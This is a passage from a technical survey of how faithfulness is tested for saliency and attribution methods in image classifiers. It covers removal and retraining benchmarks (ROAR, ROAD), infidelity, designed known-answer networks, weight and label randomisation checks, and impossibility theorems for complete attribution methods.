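The top row's scores rank the useless x₃ first and the middle row's rank x₁ first, yet removing inputs gives the same result for both. Adding inputs distinguishes them, because x₁ restores the output at once and x₃ doesn't. But adding inputs can't distinguish the middle row from the bottom row, which is the only one that ranks both useful inputs above x₃.

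Wang and colleagues measure both necessity and sufficiency by recording the model's output as pixels are removed and as they are added. They average the output along each curve, using only pixels with positive scores. A low average during removal means that the necessary pixels rank high, and a high average during addition means that the sufficient pixels do.

Distinguishing necessary from sufficient features is useful for debugging. Suppose a classifier has learned to associate stop signs with their poles. It will miss signs without poles if the pole is necessary for its prediction, and report signs where there are only poles if the pole is sufficient. The second mistake is less dangerous on a road.

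### Order and proportion

These averages depend only on the ranking of the inputs. For 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), scores of 100 and 1 produce the same curves as the correct scores of 2 and 1. Wang and colleagues add a measure of proportionality, the principle that equal shares of the total score should have equal effects on the output. They delete pixels from the top of the ranking until the deleted pixels account for a share k of the total positive score. Then they restore the full picture and delete from the bottom until they reach the same share. The two outputs should be equal, and the measure averages the difference between them over all values of k.

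For example, take 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with scores of 2, 1 and 1. Half of the total score belongs to x₁ and half to x₂ and x₃. Deleting either half lowers the output by 2, so the scores are proportional. For 6x₁ + x₂ + x₃, the same scores would still rank x₁ correctly, but deleting the first half would lower the output by 6 and deleting the second would lower it by 2. A matching measure for sufficiency adds pixels instead of deleting them.

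Wang and colleagues applied all four measures to VGG16 on 9,600 ImageNet images. They used 50 points on the line from a black baseline to each image for Integrated Gradients, and 50 copies of each image with 20% noise for SmoothGrad.

| Measure | Methods that did relatively well |
|---|---|
| Necessity, order | DeepLIFT |
| Sufficiency, order | Grad-CAM |
| Necessity, proportion | Saliency Map, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad |
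| Sufficiency, proportion | Layer-wise relevance propagation, Guided Backpropagation |

No method was consistently best, and the leading methods were only slightly ahead on proportionality. Integrated Gradients was not clearly more proportional than the Saliency Map, even though it satisfies completeness and the Saliency Map does not. The researchers attribute this to completeness fixing only the total of the scores, not the effect of any smaller share. They left Internal Influence out of this comparison, although two of them had helped invent it.

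For these results, the researchers multiplied the gradient and SmoothGrad by the input. This scaling matters because deleting an input is a large change, while the plain gradient describes the effect of small ones. In the earlier house example, deleting the floor area lowers the price more than deleting the bathrooms, as the scaled scores predict and the plain gradient doesn't. A removal test is therefore a fairer test of attribution than of influence.

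### Sensitivity-n and infidelity

Marco Ancona and colleagues proposed a stricter condition called sensitivity-n. The attributions of any n inputs must add up to the change in output when we remove those inputs together. If n is the total number of inputs, this is completeness. The product x₁x₂ at (2, 3) shows how the methods compare for smaller n. SmoothGrad equals the gradient for this function, so the two share a column.

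| Removed | Actual fall in output | Gradient or SmoothGrad, times input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| x₂ | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 6 | 12 | 6 |

The scaled gradient satisfies sensitivity-1 and Integrated Gradients satisfies sensitivity-2. No scores could satisfy both, because each input would need a score of 6 and the two scores would have to add up to 6. In practice, researchers relax the condition by removing many different sets of inputs and computing the correlation between the summed attributions and the changes in output.

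Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace the correlation with an average squared error, which they call infidelity:

$$\text{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here I is a random change that we subtract from the input x, and Φ lists the scores per unit of change. IᵀΦ is the fall in output that the scores predict, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall. If the three removals in the table are equally likely, the gradient's infidelity is (0 + 0 + 36)/3 = 12 and that of Integrated Gradients is (9 + 9 + 0)/3 = 6. The lowest possible infidelity is 4, which occurs when both attributions are 4. But if we remove only one input at a time, the gradient's infidelity is 0 and that of Integrated Gradients is 9.

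The choice of removals therefore decides which method scores best, as Yeh and colleagues prove in general form. When the changes are tiny and affect one input at a time, the gradient is the best explanation. When the only change is a jump to the baseline, the best explanations are exactly those that satisfy completeness. Removing single features completely favours occlusion, which measures the effect of each removal directly. Removing sets of features chosen at random in a certain way favours the Shapley value.

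For pictures, they removed square patches, because the neighbours of a single missing pixel reveal most of what it contained. They used this test for scores multiplied by the difference between input and baseline. For unscaled scores on handwritten digits (MNIST), they instead moved the picture to a baseline with random noise added. The table gives the infidelities, where lower is better.

| Method | Digits, unscaled | Digits, scaled | CIFAR-10, scaled | ImageNet, scaled |
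|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.12 | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.84 | 1.89 | 13.94 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.75 | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Scores fitted to the test | 0.51 | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

SmoothGrad has lower infidelity than the plain gradient in every column, though the difference on ImageNet is negligible. Integrated Gradients has lower infidelity than the plain gradient on digits but not on CIFAR-10. Yeh and colleagues explain that smoothing can help when the scores fluctuate between neighbouring inputs much more than the network's response does, because the scores' errors then often have opposite signs and cancel in the average.

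The researchers computed the scores in the bottom row to minimise infidelity, so low values are expected there. These values are the best possible, and even the best of the three methods has about four to six times as much infidelity. On ImageNet, Guided Backpropagation scored 0.15, better than all three, although its results can differ between networks that compute the same function in different ways.

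Infidelity also depends on the scale of the scores, so a method can rank every pixel correctly and still have high infidelity. For the function 3x, the correct score is 3, and scores of 6 and 0 have the same infidelity because both are off by 3.

### Retraining after removal

In a removal test, the output may fall only because the altered picture looks unnatural, as the background section mentioned. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet-50, an image network, to 76.7% accuracy on ImageNet, then replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on pictures altered this way reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still there and the original network couldn't use it.

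ROAR (remove and retrain), a test published in 2019, builds on this result. For a given attribution method, it ranks the pixels of every training and test picture, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trains five new networks from scratch. If accuracy is still high, the removed pixels held little information that the remaining ones lack.

They first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. When they removed features in this order without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the 12 useless features were gone.

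The table shows the percentage of test pictures that the retrained networks classified correctly in two datasets, Food-101 (kinds of food) and Birdsnap (species of bird). Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 84.5% for Food-101 and 66.7% for Birdsnap. A good ranking gives low accuracy when the top pixels are removed. In the "kept" columns, Hooker and colleagues reversed the test and kept only the top 10% of pixels, so a good ranking gives high accuracy.

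| Ranking | Food: top 50% removed | Food: top 90% removed | Food: top 10% kept | Birds: top 90% removed | Birds: top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.8 | 68.4 | 68.1 | 38.1 | 37.2 |
| Edge detector | 78.9 | 69.6 | 69.1 | 44.3 | 44.8 |
| Gradient | 83.1 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 56.1 | 57.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 83.8 | 80.9 | 82.4 | 60.3 | 62.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 84.0 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 65.0 | 64.6 |
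| Squared SmoothGrad | 64.8 | 8.3 | 73.1 | 12.4 | 55.3 |

When the top-ranked pixels are missing, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all do worse than a random ranking, and SmoothGrad does worst. Squared SmoothGrad, which here squares each noisy gradient before averaging, does far better than any other method in the table. Hooker and colleagues got similar results with VarGrad and observed that both methods tend to remove whole objects.

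The "kept" columns nearly reverse this order. SmoothGrad does best there, so a user who cared about sufficiency would choose it. Hooker and colleagues give these results little weight because the methods differ less when inputs are kept than when they are removed.

On the food pictures, SmoothGrad's top 10% of pixels are enough for 83.3% accuracy, and its bottom 10%, left after the top 90% are removed, are enough for 83.1%. One likely reason the two results are so close is that the researchers ranked signed scores. This puts the pixels with the most negative slopes at the bottom, although they can matter as much as those with the most positive slopes. In the linear function 3x₁ − 5x₂, for example, x₂ ranks last although it has the larger effect. Squaring the scores ranks them by size regardless of sign, and when Hooker and colleagues did this for the gradient and Integrated Gradients, both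 methods did slightly better than random. The claim that these methods are worse than random therefore applies only to signed rankings, whereas a published Saliency Map uses absolute values.

Other researchers also found that Integrated Gradients does badly in this test. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy on CIFAR-10 didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports a poor result on the same dataset and concludes that satisfying axioms such as completeness doesn't replace the need for benchmarks.

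### Objections to retraining

The retrained network differs from the one that produced the scores. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. The argument is weaker when accuracy doesn't drop. For the car classifier that relies on the highway, a faithful map ranks the highway first. Once the highway is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the cars themselves, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map does badly on the test. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as a test of whether a method finds the dataset's key features, more than the features one particular model uses.

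Redundant inputs cause a related problem. If two features carry the same information, removing one leaves accuracy unchanged even if the original network used only that one. Hooker and colleagues try to detect this redundancy by removing pixels in stages and looking for the sudden drop in accuracy that occurs once the last copy is gone.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the answer. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) raised this objection early, pointing out that a retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe the problem using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable tells us about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the altered picture.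 Then

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask would add to the altered picture. It is zero if the mask is visible in the picture, as it usually is when every missing pixel has the same colour.

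Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and the explanation correctly marks the object. Removing the object leaves only background, so the first term is 0. But the grey patch that replaces it shows where it was, so the second term is 1 bit. The retrained network can be right every time, so a perfect explanation gets the worst possible result.

Rong and colleagues found the same effect in real pictures. They trained a network to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into their ten classes from the masks alone, without any pixel values. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients (averaging the Integrated Gradients maps of noisy copies), the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures. This suggests another reason accuracy stayed so high in the ROAR results for SmoothGrad.

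### ROAD

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), hides the mask by filling in each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If some neighbours are also missing, ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together as a set of linear equations, which a computer can do quickly. It also adds a little random noise to keep a network from recognising the filled-in pixels by their smoothness.

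The filled-in pictures look more natural, so retraining is almost unnecessary. The table shows how closely different versions of the test agree on the ranking of eight attribution methods. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no agreement.

| Versions compared | One fixed colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
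| Most and least important pixels first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important pixels first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important pixels first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Skipping the retraining reduced the time for one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. The near-zero agreement between the fixed-colour tests shows that they can't all be measuring the same property. Versions that agree could still share a bias, so agreement doesn't prove that any of them is right.

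Changing how the removed pixels were filled also changed the ranking. When the researchers removed the most important pixels first and filled them with a fixed colour, plain Integrated Gradients ranked first, followed by its VarGrad, squared and SmoothGrad versions. With neighbour averages, the SmoothGrad version moved from last to first, followed by plain Integrated Gradients, the squared version and the VarGrad version. Removing the least important pixels first gave the same order.

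### Blurred maps

A mask's shape can still affect the results when the mask is hidden. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; updated 2026) compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of birds, either as scattered pixels or as a single rectangle. With half of each picture missing, retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy for scattered pixels and 28.2% for rectangles. With 90% missing, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. Neither method uses any information about a network, but a rectangle can hide a whole bird, while scattered gaps leave enough of it to recognise.

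These figures cast doubt on the success of squared SmoothGrad, which reduced accuracy on Birdsnap to 33.0% and 12.4% at the same levels of removal. The numbers aren't directly comparable because the datasets and training procedures differ. Still, a method that removes compact areas could lower accuracy far more than removing scattered random pixels does, even if the method isn't faithful, and Hooker and colleagues didn't use random rectangles as a control.

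Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of nine methods and controls before running the tests, using one filter that averages nearby scores and another that takes the largest. Across three datasets and three levels of removal, averaging lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, and taking the largest lowered it in 74. Averaging also improved the ROAD results in 78 comparisons, and taking the largest improved them in 76, although many of the differences were small.

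The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a filter that sees only the map can't add information about the network. Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR result is not by itself evidence that a map is more informative. They prove this with a small example in which the label equals x₁ and x₂ is irrelevant. The original map marks x₁ or x₂, depending on the model, and the processed map always marks x₁. Removing x₁ destroys all information about the label, so the processed map gets a better result even though that map is the same for every model.

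That conclusion is correct, but it doesn't show that blurring makes maps less faithful. A filter can improve an estimate without adding information. If neighbouring pixels have similar importance and the scores contain random errors, averaging them brings each score closer to its true value, as averaging several thermometer readings does. The experiment with rectangles is stronger evidence against the benchmark, because a random rectangle contains no estimate of importance that a filter could improve.

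Among the unprocessed maps, mask compactness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy, depending on the dataset and the amount removed. Song and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a measure of compactness with any ROAR result.

### The ranking since 2019

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) also uses ROAD to compare networks. It studies adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures altered slightly to cause mistakes. On CIFAR-10, this concentrated the gradient maps on fewer pixels but reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 90.9% to 80.5%. It also made the maps less stable relative to changes in the network's output. The researchers added a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps during training, and report that this improved stability without reducing faithfulness measured by ROAD. They tested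 the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on three datasets, using 1,000 pictures from each that all the networks classified correctly.

A comparison between networks is harder to interpret than one between methods. If the output falls more slowly for one network, its map may be worse, or the network may be less affected by missing pixels. Adversarial training is meant to make networks less sensitive to changes in their input, so the second explanation is plausible here. Testing random pixel rankings on each network would help distinguish the two explanations.

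ROAR's 2019 ranking doesn't hold up well. It put squared SmoothGrad far ahead and ordinary SmoothGrad behind both the gradient and Integrated Gradients. In the ROAD test, which hides the mask, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients did better than both the plain and squared versions. The infidelity results also favour SmoothGrad over the gradient. For Guided Backpropagation, however, the squared version was among the best methods in the ROAD test.

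It remains unclear whether the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients is more faithful. Rong and colleagues didn't include the plain gradient, the ranking by infidelity depends on the dataset, and the 2020 comparison on VGG16 found the two methods about equally proportional. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that evaluations on the same benchmarks reach incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

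Most of these results come from convolutional networks such as VGG16 and ResNet, and they may not carry over to transformers. In the graininess measurements described earlier, SmoothGrad hardly changed the gradient maps of a vision transformer. If it changes the pixel rankings equally little, plain gradients and SmoothGrad will score almost the same in removal tests on that model.

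## Faithfulness tested against known answers and randomised networks

In a removal test, researchers have to infer what a network relies on from its response to damaged pictures. Two other kinds of test avoid this. In a known-answer test, researchers use a network or dataset whose relevant inputs they chose, and check whether an attribution method finds them. In a randomisation test, they destroy what a network has learned and check whether the explanation changes.

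### Designed data and trained networks

The easiest way to get a known answer is to train a network on artificial pictures in which certain objects determine the class. But the network may ignore some of those objects and still be perfectly accurate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed this in *AttributionLab* with two training pictures. One contained two rectangles and the other two round shapes, and each picture had one object in the centre and one near the edge. The trained network classified both pictures correctly, even when it saw only the objects near the edge, but it did no better than guessing when it saw only the central ones. A map highlighting both objects would therefore match the design of the data but be wrong about which objects the network used.

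### A network set by hand

Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the network's weights by hand as well. Each of their pictures has four patches of different colours on a dark background with red, green and blue values of (20, 20, 20). The network has to name the patch colour with the most pixels. It recognises a colour value N with a few ReLUs:

$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big),\qquad I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

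For whole numbers, the first function is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise, so the second is 1 only if x equals N. A pixel has the right colour if all three of its values match, and later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel of the winning colour supports the answer equally, every pixel of another patch colour counts against it, and the background is irrelevant.

To imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs, the researchers added units that switch on for any colour outside the design and randomly alter the counts.

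They scored each map by precision, the share of its total absolute score that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, how fully it covers those pixels. A method passed if its F1 score was at least 0.5. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline and passed with the background colour as the baseline, although a person can hardly tell the two colours apart. The design does not include black pixels, and changing a pixel from black to the background colour changes the output. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients correctly attributes that change to background pixels, but the known answer treats the background as the reference, so the failure comes from the choice of baseline. In another version of the test, with white pixels on a black background, Integrated Gradients had almost perfect precision and recall on nearly every picture.

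The study doesn't include the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, but we can work out what they return for a single detector. Over real-valued inputs, I_N is a triangle that rises from 0 at N − 1 to 1 at N and falls back to 0 at N + 1. It has no derivative at the peak, where backpropagation happens to return 1 if the slope at each ReLU's kink is set to zero. SmoothGrad averages equal amounts of rising and falling slope, so it returns 0 for a pixel value that exactly matches. This is correct as a measure of influence, since random changes in either direction lower the detector's output equally, but it would be wrong as an attribution because the match produced the output.

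Integrated Gradients can give the correct attribution for this detector, but only with enough steps. The output of the detector for 255 rises only in the last 1/235 of the path from 20 to 255. With 50 steps and slopes taken at the right-hand end of each, the attribution is 235/50 = 4.7 instead of 1.

A method that passes a test in AttributionLab has found the relevant pixels in the network tested. Zhang and colleagues don't take this as proof that the method works on other networks, because theirs only partly resemble trained ones and include no transformers. A failure is stronger evidence, since one counterexample refutes the claim that the method, with the settings tested, works for every network of a given kind.

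### Removal tests checked against the known answer

The same networks can also be used to check the removal tests. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight methods by F1 and compared the result with the rankings from three removal tests: insertion (adding pixels in order of their scores), deletion (removing them) and sensitivity-n. The paper's printed correlations don't match the rankings in its appendix, so the table gives both the printed correlations and those recalculated from the appendix.

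| Removal test | With unseen-colour disturbance, printed | Recalculated | Without disturbance, printed | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | −0.36 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | −0.19 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

Either way, removal tests agree better with the known answer when unfamiliar colours don't disturb the network. This supports the earlier worry about unnatural pictures, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison covers only eight methods, and the appendix bases F1 on the supporting pixels in one condition and on all relevant pixels in the other.

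### Do gradients mark the features that separate classes?

Setting a network's weights by hand makes the correct attribution known, but the network is artificial. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) examined whether inputs with larger absolute gradients matter more to the predictions of trained networks.

The first experiment used DiffROAR, a variant of the retraining test. It keeps only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients in one copy of each picture and only the k% with the smallest in another, then trains a new network on each set of copies. The score is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with ten broad categories, the score was negative whenever k was below about 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients predicted the class better. Results for other architectures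 varied. At k = 20%, the score was about −5 percentage points for DenseNet-121, +2 for Inception V3 and +1 for VGG11, and adversarial training raised it to about +15 for all three.

Ranking by absolute size avoids the problem with ROAR's signed rankings, but the other objections to retraining still apply. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained networks may use different features from the original, so they built a dataset with a known answer.

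Each picture in the BlockMNIST dataset consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a pattern of lines that is the same in every picture. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. The trained networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet their gradients highlighted both blocks. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

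Shah and colleagues suspected feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one picture also shows features that matter in other pictures. The gradient in the pattern block would then reflect the digits that other pictures have in that position. To test this, they trained new networks on pictures with the digit always at the top. The gradients of these networks highlighted the digit and left the pattern dark, as the hypothesis predicts. Randomness left over from the start of training is a less likely explanation, because on four real datasets the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before it and uncorrelated with them.

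### A theorem about leakage

Shah and colleagues prove that leakage can occur on a simpler dataset. Each example has ten inputs, all 0 except one, which is +1 or −1. The non-zero input is always among the first five, and its sign is the class. The proof concerns infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer that separate the two classes by the widest margin. For one such classifier, the gradient has the same size for each of the first five inputs, whichever one is non-zero, and is zero for the other five. Networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way in practice.

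The linear function f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ shows why. It classifies every example correctly. If x₃ = 1 and the other inputs are 0, the gradient is 1 for each of the first five inputs. This is the correct influence, because putting a signal in x₁ would change the output as much as changing x₃ does, but it doesn't identify which input decided this case. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero does, giving 1 to x₃ and 0 to the rest.

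Shah and colleagues accept that the gradient responds to possible changes in the pattern block, but they object that users will read the bright pixels as the parts of the picture that mattered. Their data support the first point. Networks that had only seen digits at the top were about 55% accurate when the digit was at the bottom, little better than guessing. So the gradient was dark where the network had barely learned to recognise digits and bright where it had learned to. BlockMNIST is therefore good evidence against treating a Saliency Map as an attribution, but it does little to show that the gradient mismeasures the network's sensitivity.

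Integrated Gradients handled the ten inputs correctly but failed on BlockMNIST. Shah and colleagues found that it also highlighted the pattern block, as did SmoothGrad (at three noise levels), layer-wise relevance propagation, Guided Backpropagation and occlusion. All of these methods highlighted only the digit when it was always at the top.

Cancellation could explain this for Integrated Gradients. Suppose the network subtracts one pixel from another in each block, and both pixels equal 1 in the pattern. With a baseline of zero, their attributions are 1 and −1. A map of absolute values shows two bright pixels, even though the block contributes nothing overall. Blanking out one pixel changes the score, but blanking out the whole pattern doesn't. The occlusion results fit this account, because the patches were 5 or 10 pixels wide and the blocks were 28. The known answer in BlockMNIST is therefore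 reliable for the block as a whole, but it doesn't determine what each pixel's score should be.

### Randomised weights and randomised labels

Adebayo and colleagues needed no known answer for their 2018 tests. Their parameter test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. In the main version, they randomised the layers cumulatively from the output back to the input, which took 17 steps for Inception V3. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained.

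The label test shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network does no better than chance on new pictures. If its maps still look like those of a properly trained network, they can't explain how labels relate to pictures.

The plain gradient changed clearly in both tests, and SmoothGrad changed substantially when the labels were random. Guided Backpropagation barely changed when the weights were randomised. Integrated Gradients maps still showed a recognisable bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of Inception, and the rankings of absolute scores before and after randomisation stayed highly correlated. But the correlation between the signed rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

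### Why the image stays visible

A linear model w·x explains the mixed result. The gradient and SmoothGrad both equal w, so they become white noise if we replace w with random numbers. Integrated Gradients equals (x − x′)w, where x′ is the baseline, so it becomes a noisy copy of the picture. (Adebayo and colleagues print half the correct value for Integrated Gradients because of an error in the integral.) If a handwritten digit has a black background and the baseline is also black, Integrated Gradients gives every background pixel zero whatever the weights are, so the digit stands out in the map of any network.

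We can calculate how similar two such maps are. Suppose a share q of the pixels is black, the digit's pixels all have a brightness of 1, and the two networks have unrelated weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative. If tied pixels share their average rank, the expected rank correlation between the absolute scores in a large picture is

$$\rho=\frac{3q}{3q+(1-q)^2}$$

If 80% of the pixels are black, the correlation is 0.98, even though the networks' weights are unrelated. With signed scores, it is 0. The formula doesn't apply to photographs, which have few perfectly black pixels, but the factor x − x′ still makes the scores of pixels near the baseline small in every network's map.

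Shah and colleagues list Integrated Gradients among the methods that don't respond to randomisation. That is too harsh, since the signs and exact values do change. In the linear example, both maps correctly show what each network computes. But a person who sees the outline of a bird may mistake it for what the network learned.

Pictures can also show through without any multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one random 3 × 3 filter over a picture, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient for the pixel at position (i, j) is

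$$\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

where w is the filter and a is 1 if the unit at that position is on and 0 if it is off. In a uniform area the same units are on around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient. The map of this untrained network therefore traces edges, and it does so because of the network's design.

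### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a good map of a trained network should highlight it, and a random network may respond to it as well. The two maps can then look alike even if the method is working properly. They propose comparing trained and random networks over several tasks that could involve the same picture:

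$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,P(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here S(x; M) is the map of picture x for network M, M_t is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The last factor is the probability of the task given the picture.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the trained network needs only part of the picture. In one, the network detects whether the bottom half of a digit is missing. In another, each picture contains a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and separate networks learn to identify the digit or the added shape. A third task places two small ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label. For both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient, the maps differed clearly from those of a random network, and in the tasks with several objects they highlighted the relevant one. Yona and Greenfeld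 conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to Guided Backpropagation.

This shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to training, but the method still has other faults, such as giving different scores to networks that compute the same function. The evidence is also limited to example maps judged by eye. In the paired pictures, the gradient highlighted only the relevant picture, even though it could be in either position. On BlockMNIST, the gradient also highlighted parts of the other block. The two studies used different networks and pictures, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

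The order of randomisation matters too, and *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises tests that start with the top layer. A small network with hidden unit z = ReLU(x₁) and output 3z illustrates one difficulty with that order. Here x₂ has no effect on the output. Replacing the 3 with a random number changes the size of x₁'s score, and perhaps its sign, but x₂ must still get zero. A faithful method therefore ranks x₁ first by absolute score before and after, and a test that requires the ranking to change would wrongly fail it. Randomising the bottom layer as well removes the problem, because x₂ can then affect the output.

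The choice of similarity measure alone can decide the outcome, since the same pair of maps had a correlation of 0.98 under one measure and 0 under another. Signed rankings are the stricter choice for Integrated Gradients because its signs carry information. Absolute rankings are closer to what people see when maps are displayed without signs.

Researchers still use the 2018 procedure on newer designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a vision transformer called HiT and reports little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, though somewhat more by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, but the test only shows that the maps depend on the weights. A program that used a network's weights to seed a random-number generator and returned the resulting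 numbers as scores would also pass.

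## What has been proved about the limits of these methods

Tests on particular networks can't show how much an attribution reveals about untested networks. Several theorems address this gap by covering every network in a large class. The broadest is about complete methods such as Integrated Gradients.

### A theorem about complete and linear methods

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who wants to know how a model behaves near an input x. For example, a rejected loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would raise the probability of acceptance. The user sees the attributions and must choose between two descriptions of the model, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income".

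Let a be the user's worst-case chance of answering correctly among models that fit the first description, and b the same for the second. Tossing a coin gives a = b = 1/2, and always answering "rises" gives a = 1 and b = 0. Any rule that ignores the attributions has a + b = 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a + b can't exceed 1 for any rule that uses only the attributions, if four conditions hold:

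- The method is complete.
- The method is linear, in the sense that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. (This follows from completeness, linearity and sensitivity(b) as stated earlier.)
- The user asks about changes of up to δ in one feature, and at least some of the baselines differ from x by more than δ in that feature.
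- The class of models is rich enough to contain functions with any chosen behaviour within δ of x and straight pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition, but linear models don't.

For a sum of single-feature functions, the first two conditions force the attribution of feature j to be f_j(x_j) − f_j(x′_j), where x′ is the baseline. This depends only on the function's values at the input and the baseline. The following functions of one feature illustrate this, with input 2, baseline 0 and δ = 0.5.

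| Function | Output at 0 and at 2 | Integrated Gradients | Gradient at 2 | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| x − 2 ReLU(x − 1.5) | 0 and 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.95 |
| x − 1 + 2 ReLU(1.5 − x) | 2 and 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.95 |

The function in the top row rises throughout the interval from 1.5 to 2.5 and the one in the middle row falls throughout it, yet both have an attribution of 1. If a user who sees a 1 answers "rises" with probability p, the answer is correct with probability p for the rising function and 1 − p for the falling one, so a + b is at most 1. Conversely, the function in the bottom row is identical to the top one near the input but has the opposite attribution. In the general proof, Bilodeau and colleagues likewise fix the function's behaviour near x, then tilt a straight piece further away until the attribution has whatever value they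 want.

Of the three methods in the table, only Integrated Gradients is complete, so the theorem doesn't cover Saliency Maps or SmoothGrad. It does cover SHAP, a popular method that averages Shapley–Shubik attributions over many baselines. Integrated Gradients with a single baseline has the same limitation even without the factor (x_i − x′_i), because anyone who knows the input and the baseline can multiply the average slope by that factor to recover the attribution. Internal Influence therefore also has this limitation if its distribution of interest is the line from a distant baseline to the input.

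The theorem is about what a user can infer from methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients does. Some papers misreport it. For example, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) says that the two properties cannot coexist.

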